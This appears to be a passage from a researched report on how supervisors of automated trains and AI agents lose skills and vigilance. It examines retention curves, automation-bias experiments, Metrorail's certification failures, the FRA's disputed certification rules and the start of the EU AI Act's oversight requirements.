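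An employer can give a refresher to someone who has lost a skill, but someone who never learned it needs the full training course, and a refresher could leave them with false confidence. People start to relearn a lost skill as soon as they try the task again, so researchers on skill decay have to score the first attempt separately. A recertification test should also score the first attempt, before any warm-up, because a supervisor in an emergency usually gets only one.

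### How long a three-year certificate keeps a skill current

Suppose that the share of a skill a driver retains after t months without practice is exp(−t/24), where 24 is a value assumed for this example. Retention falls to 80% after about 5.4 months (t = −24 × ln(0.8)), to 61% after one year, and to 22% after 36 months, a common interval between examinations on railways. If a railway considered 80% the minimum for a safe takeover, a driver who practised only for the examination would hold a valid certificate while below standard for more than 30 of the 36 months.

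The answer depends on which curve is assumed. The table compares the assumed curve with two others that fall to 80% at about the same time, and with the straight lines that Tatel fitted to data.

| Decay curve | Falls to 80% after | Left after 12 months | Left after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, exp(−t/24) | 5.4 months | 61% | 22% |
| Power curve, (1 + t)^(−0.12) | 5.4 months | 74% | 65% |
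| Exponential with a floor, 0.6 + 0.4 exp(−t/8) | 5.5 months | 69% | 60% |
| Tatel's line for accuracy | Less than 1 month | 20% | Nothing, if the line continued |
| Tatel's line for speed | About 4 months | 52% | Nothing, if the line continued |

Tatel's lines are based on intervals of up to two years, few of them longer than one, so the last column extrapolates beyond the data. People probably still keep some of the skill at that point. The percentages for accuracy and speed also describe the gain from training, not the chance of handling an emergency correctly.

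On all five curves the driver falls below 80% within six months, but the curves differ more in how much a late refresher matters. On the curve with a floor, a driver is only slightly worse after three years than after one, so a railway that has already missed the first six months loses little more by waiting. Over the same two years, a driver on the first curve loses almost two-thirds of what remained. A railway that tested its drivers only at five months could not tell these curves apart, so it would also need to test some drivers after a year or two.

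An exponential curve would stay above 80% for the full three years only if the constant were at least 161 months instead of 24. That may be realistic for physical control in someone who has driven for 20 years, but it seems very unlikely for procedures, given how much the pilots in the 1971 experiment had forgotten after four months.

The first curve also gives a rough training schedule. If each practice session restores the skill completely, a driver needs one about every five months, or seven in three years. But practice may also slow later forgetting. If each session increased the curve's constant by 50%, the driver would reach 80% after 5.4 months, then after another 8 and another 12, so three sessions would be enough for the three years. A railway should therefore probably schedule practice closer together for new drivers and extend the gaps for drivers whose results hold up.

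### Four kinds of practice

The simplest remedy is to turn off the automation on some ordinary trips. Some evidence suggests that even occasional use of a skill helps preserve it. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when people had infrequent chances to perform a task between training and the final test. That difference is large relative to the average decline of 0.08, but it comes from comparing different studies, and the effect on speed was not significant.

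Manual running needs no extra equipment or time off the roster. It gives up some of the punctuality and energy savings that the railway bought ATO for, so quiet periods are the best time for it. It also has to remove the aids that spare drivers from making decisions. Casner and colleagues thought that flying by hand while following the flight director probably did not keep pilots' instrument skills sharp, because the pilots were following the display instead of deciding for themselves. A driver who works the brake by hand while a screen shows the ideal speed may have the same problem. Manual running on a normal day also gives no practice in handling faults.

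Simulators can provide the faults to practise on. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators could help maintain the mental skills of flying. But they found that pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the three faults no better than those who did not. They suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few failures each time. A railway should vary the faults and not announce them in advance.

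Regular practice mainly takes up drivers' working time. If 200 drivers each work 200 shifts a year, a half-day session every five months uses about 240 of their 40,000 shifts, or 0.6%. The railway also has to pay for instructors and the simulator, which would be harder for a small company to afford.

Short, frequent drills suit procedures and diagnosis, which need practice more often than handling does. Ten minutes every two weeks adds up to a little over four hours a year, about as long as one half-day session. An instructor could take a case from the railway's own fault log, describe the stopped train and ask the driver what to check first. For route knowledge, the Rail Safety and Standards Board's study recommends an inexpensive assessment in which drivers say aloud what they are looking for and what they expect next. Drivers could also do this as practice during automatic running, comparing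 each prediction with what the train does.

A person who supervises a coding agent could do a similar drill by finding and fixing one small fault a week without AI. The evidence for drills is mostly indirect, since none of these studies compared many short sessions with a few long ones. Drills also require someone to keep writing new cases, because people soon memorise the old ones.

The last remedy is to require a minimum amount of recent experience. In American aviation, pilots may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity, but they may still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years. Casner and colleagues attribute the difference to early research showing that mental skills fade faster. Such a rule is easy to administer because it needs only records, but the employer must then retrain anyone who falls short or take them off duty.

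It is hard to decide what should count as experience. The 747 pilots would have met almost any minimum based on hours in the cockpit, yet 15 of the 16 made significant navigation errors. A rule for GoA2 drivers should count only what they did themselves, for example by requiring 20 manual station stops and two unfamiliar faults handled in the past five months. Drivers whose trains had too few faults could make up the number in a simulator.

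## Can training keep a supervisor attentive and sceptical?

Practice keeps a skill ready for use, but the supervisor still has to notice that something is wrong. The Docklands attendant whose train derailed in 2009 had kept in practice but did not notice the position of the points.

Training can make people more sceptical of a machine, mainly by letting them see it fail. There is little evidence that training can keep them alert through a long, quiet shift.

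### Why competent people miss failures

Attention declines during monitoring. Norman Mackworth, whose research is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

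A related problem is cognitive underload, in which people perform worse because a task demands too little of them. *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (Robinson, Waters and colleagues, 2015) describes a theory that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an easy task and is then too small when the task suddenly becomes hard. Another theory is that people put less effort into work that looks easy. Motivated people can resist underload for a while. The paper also relays a warning that many studies of time on task did not control for the time of day, rest breaks or rosters, so boredom may not explain all of the decline in performance.

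Failures are also easy to miss because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%. People who almost never find anything get used to answering "no" and stop looking sooner. The supervisor of a reliable train or AI agent may see a serious failure far less often than once in a hundred checks, and failures become rarer as the machine improves.

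Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or its silence without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

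Some experiments probably exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that several studies that found automation bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and had good reason to rush. The four studies in the survey that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their own work. But the wrong suggestions still misled the radiologists, who were also experts.

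People also neglect to check automation when manual tasks compete for their attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Giving an idle supervisor a second job to prevent drowsiness may therefore lead them to stop watching the automation.

### Experiments with train drivers

*Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) reports a simulator experiment in which 26 drivers worked for two hours under manual or automated driving. Fatigue rose significantly over time, on both physiological measures and the drivers' own ratings, but the researchers found no effect of automation. With so few drivers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

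*Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 32 professional drivers worked for two hours at different grades of automation. Those at an intermediate grade became more tired than those at a high grade, who monitored trains from a control centre and drove them remotely during disruptions. The control-centre group reported a higher workload. This suggests that the amount of work left for the person may matter more than the grade itself, although the two groups also differed in where they sat and what they watched.

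Drivers say automation leaves them too little to do. Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, in *Automation in Railway Operations*, asked 29 drivers and 13 signallers to rate their workload against their ideal level. With automation, drivers rated their workload well below ideal, while signallers rated theirs close to it. But the signallers' sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so they had little time to get bored.

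Tiredness matters mainly if it makes people miss things. Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012), in *Level of automation*, trained 40 students to drive a simple simulated train at one of four levels of automation. They then made a signal fail twice, once in the first 10 minutes and once after more than an hour, and measured how far the train was from the danger when the student began emergency braking. Students using the autopilot did worst on average, and only they showed a trend towards getting worse with time. Students in a basic simulator may behave differently from working drivers.

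Robinson and colleagues tried asking drivers questions as a remedy. Nine qualified drivers each made two trips of about two hours in a simulator, driving by hand at no more than 30 miles per hour and without station stops. On one trip, the experimenter asked a short question every mile about the track, the instruments or a possible emergency. The drivers felt better after that trip. From a list of eight words such as "active" and "lively", they chose an average of 5.2 to describe themselves, compared with 1.7 after the trip without questions. They also rated themselves as less sleepy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

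The drivers' performance did not change. On each trip, the group missed two of the 27 track workers it passed. Robinson and colleagues also silenced a warning tone that drivers expect to hear at certain points on the track, and on both trips the drivers often failed to report that it was missing. The unfamiliar route may have kept them alert even without the questions. The drivers mostly liked the questions in the simulator but did not want them on a real train.

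Another approach is to detect low vigilance with sensors. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) gave 14 drivers three automated simulator drives at GoA2, with a 55-minute memory task during the second to tire them. On the third drive, they reacted more slowly to objects on the track and missed more reminders to press the dead man's handle, a device that checks that the driver is still responsive, but neither change was statistically significant. Of the eight measures, only heart rate variability changed significantly. The researchers predicted that it would rise with fatigue and reported that it fell, yet they said every result went in the expected direction. A railway would need clearer evidence before using such a sensor to decide who is fit to continue.

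### Training people with failures

The best evidence on training comes from a group in Berlin that used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Trainees supervised the system with a computer aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. In the group's first experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees see the aid give wrong diagnoses and only told the others that this could happen. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that the trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did no more checking than the others while the aid indicated that all was well.

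Bahner and colleagues then tried the opposite. About half of their 23 engineering students trained with an aid that failed to report two of the ten faults, and the rest were only told that it might fail. All of them then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It missed two faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Measure | Told that the aid could fail | Saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
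| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Seeing the alarm fail therefore made students watch for faults it might miss, but did not make them question its diagnoses. They learned to guard only against the kind of failure they had seen, so a training course should include every important way the equipment can fail. For an AI agent, that might mean both a harmful command that raises no warning and a confident but wrong explanation.

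By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the others. They had apparently learned the same lesson from a real failure. The advantage of training is that people can first experience such a failure where it does no harm.

The same group found that seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to follow its wrong advice later in the same session. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students an aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Of those who had not seen it fail before, 20.4% followed the wrong advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail at the start. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. Trust in the aid gradually recovered after the early failure, which suggests that people need reminders, but the experiment did not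 follow the students beyond the day.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it, but four of them apparently had not taken in what they saw. An assessor who recorded only which readings they opened would have given them full marks.

The 2010 review was more pessimistic and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some trained students still made mistakes. They also suggest that seeing a failure works much better than hearing about one.

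Training also failed to fully protect doctors from AI errors in a recent trial. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the trial, in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Doctors who received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot that combines a lecture with diagnostic practice using a chatbot, notes that researchers have done little to evaluate automation bias in early medical training.

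Knowledge of the subject may help more than general knowledge of AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, found much less automation bias among those with a higher level of professional training (an odds ratio of 0.09). The sample was small and the residents read written cases instead of images, but the result is plausible because someone who can form their own view of a case can compare the AI's answer with it.

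More scepticism can also mean rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. The cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice that contradicted their own answer. A training course should test for both errors, because a supervisor who keeps stopping an agent that is working correctly will soon face pressure to stop checking.

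### Can an exam predict the sixth quiet hour?

Critics of certification could argue that an employer cannot tell from a certificate whether its holder will be paying attention during a shift. A candidate in an exam is rested, knows someone is watching and expects something to go wrong, whereas a supervisor in the sixth hour of a quiet shift is tired and alone, and has good reason to expect no problems.

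This argument is mostly right. An assessor could run a six-hour simulator session with one failure near the end, but candidates would still know it was an exam. Testing 200 drivers this way would also take 1,200 hours of their time and produce one result each.

An exam may still reveal candidates' checking habits. Among Bahner and colleagues' students, those who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. So an assessor might learn more from how candidates check routine results than from whether they catch one failure. But the students knew they were in an experiment, and they worked for less than two hours. The rail experiments did not test anyone in a sixth hour either, so the size of the problem at that point is unknown.

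With AI agents, the attention problem may start much sooner. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used agents reported that their attention often shifted elsewhere while the agent worked. Some deliberately checked less when the stakes were low, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking properly. People could also keep messaging an AI system without thinking about its output, so an activity log is poor evidence of oversight.

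### Changing the job instead

The simplest response to fatigue is a shorter watch, but each new supervisor needs time to find out what the system is doing. The process operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason. If each handover takes 15 minutes of overlap, changing supervisors every half-hour adds 50% to staff time, compared with 12.5% for every two hours. Half-hour watches make sense only where a missed failure would be very serious or a handover is quick. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, which would also give them practice.

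Supervisors can also be given more to do during the watch, but the task should require them to think about the system. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A better task might be to predict where the train will start braking, or what an agent will change next, and then check the prediction. Unrelated work, such as answering email, could make matters worse by competing for attention. Automation can also remove useful activity, such as working the doors at each station.

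Unannounced tests are the most direct reply to the argument about exams. If they happen often enough, they also expose people to failures more often and remind them that the machine can be wrong. One test a year, the minimum for American engineers, can do little of this. The tests would also have to cover different kinds of failure, because what the students learned was so specific.

Where equipment can detect a fault, an alarm is the obvious answer because it does not tire. But people come to depend on alarms, as shown by the 80% who overlooked the first unreported fault. A missing alarm is also hard to notice, judging by the drivers who failed to report the silent warning tone. The equipment should therefore check its own alarms and stop the train or the agent if they fail.

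Display design can help people who look at information but miss what it shows. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, students had to open readings one at a time, for ten seconds each, and work out whether they were consistent. A display that put the readings side by side and marked any mismatch would do part of this for them. For a coding agent, a display could list separately every file outside the agreed folder that a command would delete.

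It should also be easy to disagree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort. If one click approves a change and rejecting it means writing a paragraph, many supervisors will approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends deliberate friction to make people stop and think, and monitoring to flag poor-quality approvals. Friction is probably best kept for the few steps that could do serious damage, since people would soon click through a warning that appeared on every command.

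### What belongs in the qualification

A qualification should cover what people can learn and retain from one shift to the next. Supervisors need to know the work well enough to judge the machine's output, and they should have seen each main type of failure for themselves. They also need to know which readings or files to check, and to show that they understand what they find.

The employer is responsible for the length of the watch, the number of systems one person supervises, and the design of alarms and displays. Someone who passed an assessment while supervising one agent for an hour has not shown that they can supervise six for an afternoon. A certificate could therefore state the conditions under which the assessment applies, much as an EU train driver's certificate names particular vehicles and lines.

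When a supervisor misses a failure at work, the employer could give them a similar one in a simulator. If they miss it again while rested and alert, they probably need more training. If they catch it easily, and colleagues also miss such failures on the same shift, retraining is unlikely to help and the employer should change the job.

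## Does certification make operation safer?

A certificate can improve safety only if its holder passed the tests, and many train operators at Washington's Metrorail had not. Even where employers test people properly, it is hard to show that certification prevents accidents. American railroads, unions and regulators are now arguing about this over rules for train dispatchers and signal employees. The accidents in question are so rare that a moderate benefit could take decades to show up in the statistics.

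### Metrorail's rules and records

Metrorail's certification rules look demanding. Operators must recertify every two years. They must score at least 75% on each of two closed-book written exams and pass a practical exam with a time limit for each task. New operators get two attempts and recertifying operators get three. Metrorail is supposed to retrain anyone who fails. Failing the last attempt bars new operators from driving trains for 12 months and recertifying operators for 18.

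Metrorail had broken these rules openly for some time. By 2022 it had stopped certifying operators, and it promised to bring 257 employees' certifications up to date. METRO Magazine reported that Metrorail took 72 operators with lapsed certificates off duty, which left too few to run trains on the Green and Yellow lines every 15 minutes, so they ran every 20 minutes instead. In January 2023 the safety commission learned that 54 operators had not received the required eight hours of practice on the main line without passengers. WUSA9 reported that Metrorail had certified one of them after nine minutes of practice.

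The next problem was harder to see because the operators held current certificates, and it showed only in their exam forms. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission described what it found in those forms in *Metrorail's noncompliance with its train operator certification requirements*, an order of 28 February 2024.

| Group | Records reviewed | Fell short of Metrorail's requirements |
|---|---|---|
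| New operators in class 23-06, mostly certified in August 2023 | 27 | 14 (52%) |
| New operators in class 23-07, mostly certified in September 2023 | 19 | 3 (16%) |
| Operators recertified in December 2022 and January 2023 | 34 | 14 (41%) |

Some operators had never attempted required tasks, such as clamping a switch in position. Others had exceeded a time limit but still passed. On eight recertification forms, the same examiner recorded exactly three minutes for a turnback, the longest time that earns a pass. In a turnback, the operator drives past a junction, changes ends and returns on the other track. The examiner may only have been rounding, but nobody reading the forms could tell whether a slow operator had passed or failed.

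After a fatal smoke accident in 2015, Metrorail began testing operators on one of the neglected tasks, quickly shutting off the ventilation that draws smoke into a train. In March 2023 Metrorail told the National Transportation Safety Board that it had audited the January records of all 37 staff due for recertification, and that every one complied. The unit that conducted the exams had also conducted the audit. The board closed its recommendation that August. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission later found January forms with no time recorded for the task.

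Examiners could also avoid recording a failure by marking the exam "incomplete", a label that Metrorail's manual reserves for emergencies and similar interruptions. Metrorail reported 19 incomplete exams in a year, four of them because the operator could not do the tasks. It then used the label to give operators more attempts than the manual allowed.

The commission did not establish why examiners passed people who had not met the standard. A shortage of operators may have contributed, since enforcing the rules had led to service cuts in 2022.

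### Two near misses

On the evening of 9 February 2023, a fire extinguisher went off in the tunnel near Shaw-Howard University station and an operator reported smoke. Metrorail evacuated the station and began turning trains back before they reached it. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W-0232* (2023) describes what happened to one of those trains at Georgia Avenue-Petworth station.

The controller wanted the operator to let the passengers off, drive forward past the junction, change ends and cross to the opposite track. The operator thought the instruction was to change ends at once and go back along the same track. Metrorail requires operators to repeat instructions in full. Doing so might have exposed the misunderstanding, but this operator did not, and the controller acknowledged the incomplete reply.

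The operator changed ends and reported being ready to move. The controller told the operator to clear the station and then change ends. The operator replied that they had already done so and asked whether to check for a proceed signal and reverse again. The controller said yes. The operator did not know that the signal and the junction were now behind the train, and the controller had missed an arrow on the screen showing which end the operator was at.

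The operator then selected Stop and Proceed, the restricted manual mode, and drove against the normal flow of traffic with no protection from oncoming trains. The train reached 15 miles per hour, the limit in that mode. It had travelled 379 feet (about 115 metres) by the time the controllers noticed and ordered the operator to stop. Metrorail let the operator and the controller keep working and did not report the event. The commission discovered it by monitoring Metrorail's data.

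A month earlier, the same operator had failed the practical exam, partly for not performing Stop and Proceed properly. Later that day, without any retraining, Metrorail set two replacement tasks (resetting an emergency brake button and a circuit breaker) and certified the operator. Two trainees had also shared the exam, one at each end of the train, so each demonstrated only some of the steps. The operator later said they had never completed a full reversal without a colleague at the other end.

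The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission concluded that inadequate training and certification were the probable cause of the incident. The gap in certification is closely connected to what happened, because a proper exam would have included a complete turnback. But the controller also misread the situation, and completing one turnback in an exam might not have prepared a new operator for confusing instructions during an emergency. The commission observed that doing a task once for certification does not replace practice.

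The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Train Movement* (2024) describes a second near miss, which provides better evidence that following the rules would have mattered. In May 2022 a trainee failed two practical exams, which should have led to a 12-month ban. Metrorail marked the first as incomplete and allowed another attempt. The trainee had failed yard communications and the turnback, but on that attempt they did not have to retake yard communications, and the examiner recorded no time for the turnback. On 26 April 2023, at Federal Center SW station, this operator misunderstood a turnback and drove towards a passenger train, stopping within 1,000 feet of it. Under Metrorail's rules, the ban would still have been in force that day.

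A different operator might have made the same mistake. Another operator did make it at the same station in September 2023, and in its summary the commission mentions a history of failed exams for only one of the two.

The commission found faulty records for several other operators involved in safety events. This is not strong evidence that poor certification leads to incidents, because faulty records were common. If half the operators in a class have faulty records, about half of the class's incidents will involve those operators even if certification makes no difference. Testing whether it does would require comparing the incident rates of operators with sound and faulty records. The commission did not need that comparison because it was checking whether Metrorail followed its own rules.

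### What followed the order

The order gave Metrorail 30 days to check the records of everyone with a current certificate, and 90 days to re-examine those whose records did not support their certification. After that, nobody without a proper certificate could work in a role that required one. Metrorail also had to plan better controls. The commission suggested observing the examiners and comparing their forms with train data, which would show whether a turnback really took three minutes.

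By August 2024 Metrorail had given the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission documents showing that its active operators now held proper certificates. It had also begun a new certification programme and trained the staff who would run it. It planned to move responsibility for the exams from the operations department, which needs operators to run the service, to the safety department. The remaining work had target dates of December 2025 for retraining people who fail and March 2026 for the exams.

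On 21 July 2024, almost two months after the deadline for the new exams, an operator near Dupont Circle changed ends and drove against the flow of traffic without first moving forward as instructed, while another passenger train was approaching. The earlier near misses involved the same kind of error. One event cannot show that the new exams failed, and the commission was still investigating it in August. But exams were never likely to eliminate the error, because the commission had also blamed the earlier events on poor radio communication and weak supervision. A controller could catch the mistake, whoever was driving, if operators had to state which end of the train they were at before moving.

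### The rules for dispatchers and signal employees

In the United States, the debate has shifted from whether a railroad follows its certification rules to whether the government should require certification at all. In May 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) extended its certification requirement, which already covered engineers and conductors, to dispatchers and signal employees. Dispatchers authorise train movements and protect people working on the track, while signal employees install, test and repair signals. Railroads would write certification programmes for the FRA to approve, much as they do for engineers.

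The Federal Railroad Administration's *Certification of Dispatchers* (2024) gives reasons for the dispatcher rule. Dispatchers do complex work, many were leaving the job, and each was covering more territory as railroads cut staff. They also had to manage failures of positive train control, the automatic protection system. A federal audit had found that dispatchers at Norfolk Southern, a large freight railroad, did not know the locations and types of trackside defect detectors on their own territory. Fortune (2024) reported that the dispatchers' union hoped the rule would stop railroads from giving people assignments they were not adequately trained for.

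On 15 May 2026 the FRA proposed to rescind both rules. It used the same estimates of costs and benefits as in 2024.

| Rule | Ten-year costs | Ten-year benefits | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | $5.4 million | $0.6 million | $4.8 million |
| Signal employees | $9.4 million | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

The Federal Railroad Administration now considers the benefits of its certification rules too small to justify the costs, and cites a presidential order on deregulation. In 2024 it accepted the same gap between costs and benefits, partly because the estimates left out harms such as environmental damage, clean-up and train delays. The agency has therefore changed its judgement without new evidence on how well certification works.

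The benefit estimates depend heavily on assumptions. The FRA reviewed five years of accidents and estimated that certifying dispatchers would prevent 30% of those that a dispatcher caused or probably caused, and 10% of those to which a dispatcher may have contributed. The agency cut the second group from ten accidents to one after railroads objected that dispatchers had no part in most of them.

Even with a higher success rate, the rule's benefits might still be smaller than its cost. If the whole $0.6 million benefit came from the first group, preventing every accident in that group would be worth about $2.1 million, less than half the cost. The case for the dispatcher rule therefore depends mostly on harms that the FRA did not count, especially the small chance of a disaster.

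### The railroads' case and the replies

In August 2026 four industry groups supported repeal in two comments, the Association of American Railroads' *Certification of Dispatchers* and *Certification of Signal Employees*. The groups argue that the FRA never identified a safety problem that certification would solve. Signal faults caused only five main-track accidents from 2023 to 2025, and more than 95% of all signal-caused accidents happened on yard or industry track, at an average of 5 miles per hour. Other federal rules already require railroads to train employees, evaluate their qualifications and manage risks.

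The groups also object to the practical burden. Small railroads often share contractors, so several companies might have to certify the same person. The groups think the FRA underestimated how long monitoring would take. The FRA allowed 17 minutes a year for each signal employee, but the groups estimate about four hours.

The railroads have a good point about the 17-minute check, because one that short can reveal little about how someone diagnoses a signal fault, and a more useful one would cost more than the FRA assumed. Their argument about existing training rules is weaker, given what the auditors found at Norfolk Southern. A railroad can have a training programme that omits knowledge its dispatchers need.

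Unions reply that the FRA has not explained why it changed its position. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, points out in *FRA Must Retain Certification Requirements for Signal Employees* (2026) that in 2024 the agency judged 80–90% of the tasks it listed for signal employees to be critical to safety. The federation would rather fix the practical problems than repeal the rule. The American Train Dispatchers Association (2026) argues that growing dependence on centralised dispatching and complex software calls for stronger federal oversight.

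When most of a job's tasks are critical to safety, mistakes could be serious, but we cannot infer from this how often people make them or how many a certificate would prevent. Even in an extremely dangerous job, a certificate might prevent few mistakes if the training is already excellent.

The unions' argument about cost is more persuasive. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *FRA Should Reverse Efforts to Gut Certification Standards* notes that one preventable accident could cost far more than the rules. Ignoring discounting, the dispatcher rule would have to lower the chance of a $100 million accident over ten years by about 4.8 percentage points to pay for itself, and the signal rule by 6.5. The federation does not estimate how much either rule would lower that chance. There were only five main-track signal accidents in three years, and most presumably cost far less than $100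 million, so a 6.5-point reduction seems a lot to expect from certification alone. The required reduction would be smaller for a costlier accident.

Thirty-five House members from both parties asked the FRA in July 2026 to reconsider, according to the American Train Dispatchers Association's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Urge FRA to Preserve Dispatcher, Signal Employee Certification* (2026). They argued that the costs were modest compared with the size of the freight industry and the possible consequences of an accident. An industry that large can afford the rules, but the same money might prevent more accidents if railroads spent it on training or equipment.

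The Federal Railroad Administration extended the comment periods by 30 days, to mid-August. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have made a final decision. The rules are still law, but the agency has stopped reviewing the railroads' programmes and is not enforcing the deadlines. If it decides against repeal, it proposes to give railroads about six to twelve more months to comply.

The FRA still supports certification in some cases. In July 2026 it proposed tougher certification standards for train crews, along with stricter English requirements for Mexican crews who bring freight trains into Texas (Funk, 2026, *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews*). Its inspectors had met crews who had trouble understanding English, including operating bulletins. This was direct evidence of a missing skill, which is a better basis for a rule than a list of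 critical tasks. The agency would still have to check whether the new test improves radio communication.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The five signal accidents are too few to show whether certification improves safety. If certification prevented 30% of such accidents, the share the FRA assumed for those caused by dispatchers, the expected number in three years would fall from 5 to 3.5. Chance alone would still produce five or more accidents in about 27% of three-year periods, and the rule would appear to have had no effect. Researchers would need nearly 90 years of data from before the rule, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

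Other changes happen at the same time as certification. American train collisions per million train-miles fell by 65.5% between 2000 and 2025. The Association of American Railroads credits technology and safety programmes, including positive train control, which is designed to prevent collisions. The Federal Railroad Administration argued in 2024 that "it stands to reason" that certification helped, since it was introduced during the decades in which safety improved.

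Certification may have made operation safer, but the trend cannot show this. Engineer certification began in 1991, so figures that start in 2000 include no earlier years for comparison. Conductor certification began in 2012, but railroads were installing positive train control over the following years. Metrorail also made two changes close together. It re-examined operators in the spring of 2024 and brought back automatic operation that December, so comparing the years before and after would mix their effects.

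Better oversight can also make a railway look less safe. Metrorail did not report the near miss of February 2023, and it was recorded only because the commission found it. If a new certification scheme brings closer monitoring, recorded incidents may rise even as actual incidents fall.

It is also unclear which part of certification would cause any improvement. The American schemes combine training standards, skill tests, medical checks, drug and alcohol checks, and a safety record that follows people to their next employer. Congress first required engineers to be certified after a 1987 collision at Chase, Maryland, killed 16 people. Investigators blamed the impairment of an engineer who had used marijuana. A driving test would probably not have prevented that accident, but a check of his history might have. Lower accident rates after certification could therefore come from keeping unfit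 people out of the job, without anyone's skills improving.

Certification may also change how people approach their training. SMART-TD, a union that represents train crews, told the FRA that engineers and conductors used to see continuing education as an inconvenience but now take it seriously because they need it to keep their certificates. This is plausible, but it is one union's impression, and the union supported the rule.

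### Comparisons that would be more informative

Researchers could count errors that happen more often than accidents. At Metrorail's 2025 average of one red-signal overrun a month, detecting a 30% reduction would still take about 12 years of data before the change and another 12 after it. For an error that occurs 1,000 times a year across a large railway, about two months of data before and after would be enough. Dispatchers' mistakes that a colleague or the software catches before they cause harm might be frequent enough. But an error that is easy to count may have little to do with serious accidents, and people may report fewer mistakes if their certificates depend on the number.

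Introducing certification at different times in different places could help separate its effect from those of other changes. If some dispatching centres, chosen by lot, introduced it two years before others, researchers could compare the two groups while both received the same new equipment. States that begin licensing an occupation in different years allow a similar comparison, although states that act early may differ from the rest in other ways. The 2024 dispatcher rule would have been a poor experiment because the two groups it created were very different and their deadlines were only eight months apart. Large railroads and commuter lines had to submit their programmes 240 days after the rule took effect, and smaller railroads 480 days after.

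A direct test of skill would be faster still. When Metrorail re-examined operators with faulty records in 2024, it could have given the same exam to a random sample of operators whose records were in order. If the first group had failed much more often, that would probably have meant that skipping tasks had let incompetent operators through. If both groups had done equally well, perhaps the operators had learned the work on the job and the missing signatures mattered less than they seemed to. If both had done badly, that would have meant that even a properly conducted exam did not ensure competence for two years. The order required new exams only for people with faulty records, so it did not provide this comparison.

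This last possibility is plausible because the 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested were also formally qualified, yet struggled to navigate without the flight computer. But the study included no unlicensed pilots, so it cannot show how much worse pilots might have performed without licensing.

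## What does the law require of people who oversee AI?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires organisations to assign competent people to oversee certain AI systems. It does not define competence or require anything like the examinations, renewal intervals and personal records that EU law requires for train drivers. Official guidance and a draft European standard fill in some of the detail, but they concentrate on how companies should design AI systems and train staff.

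### Which AI systems the rules cover

The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Both have their strictest duties when a system is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

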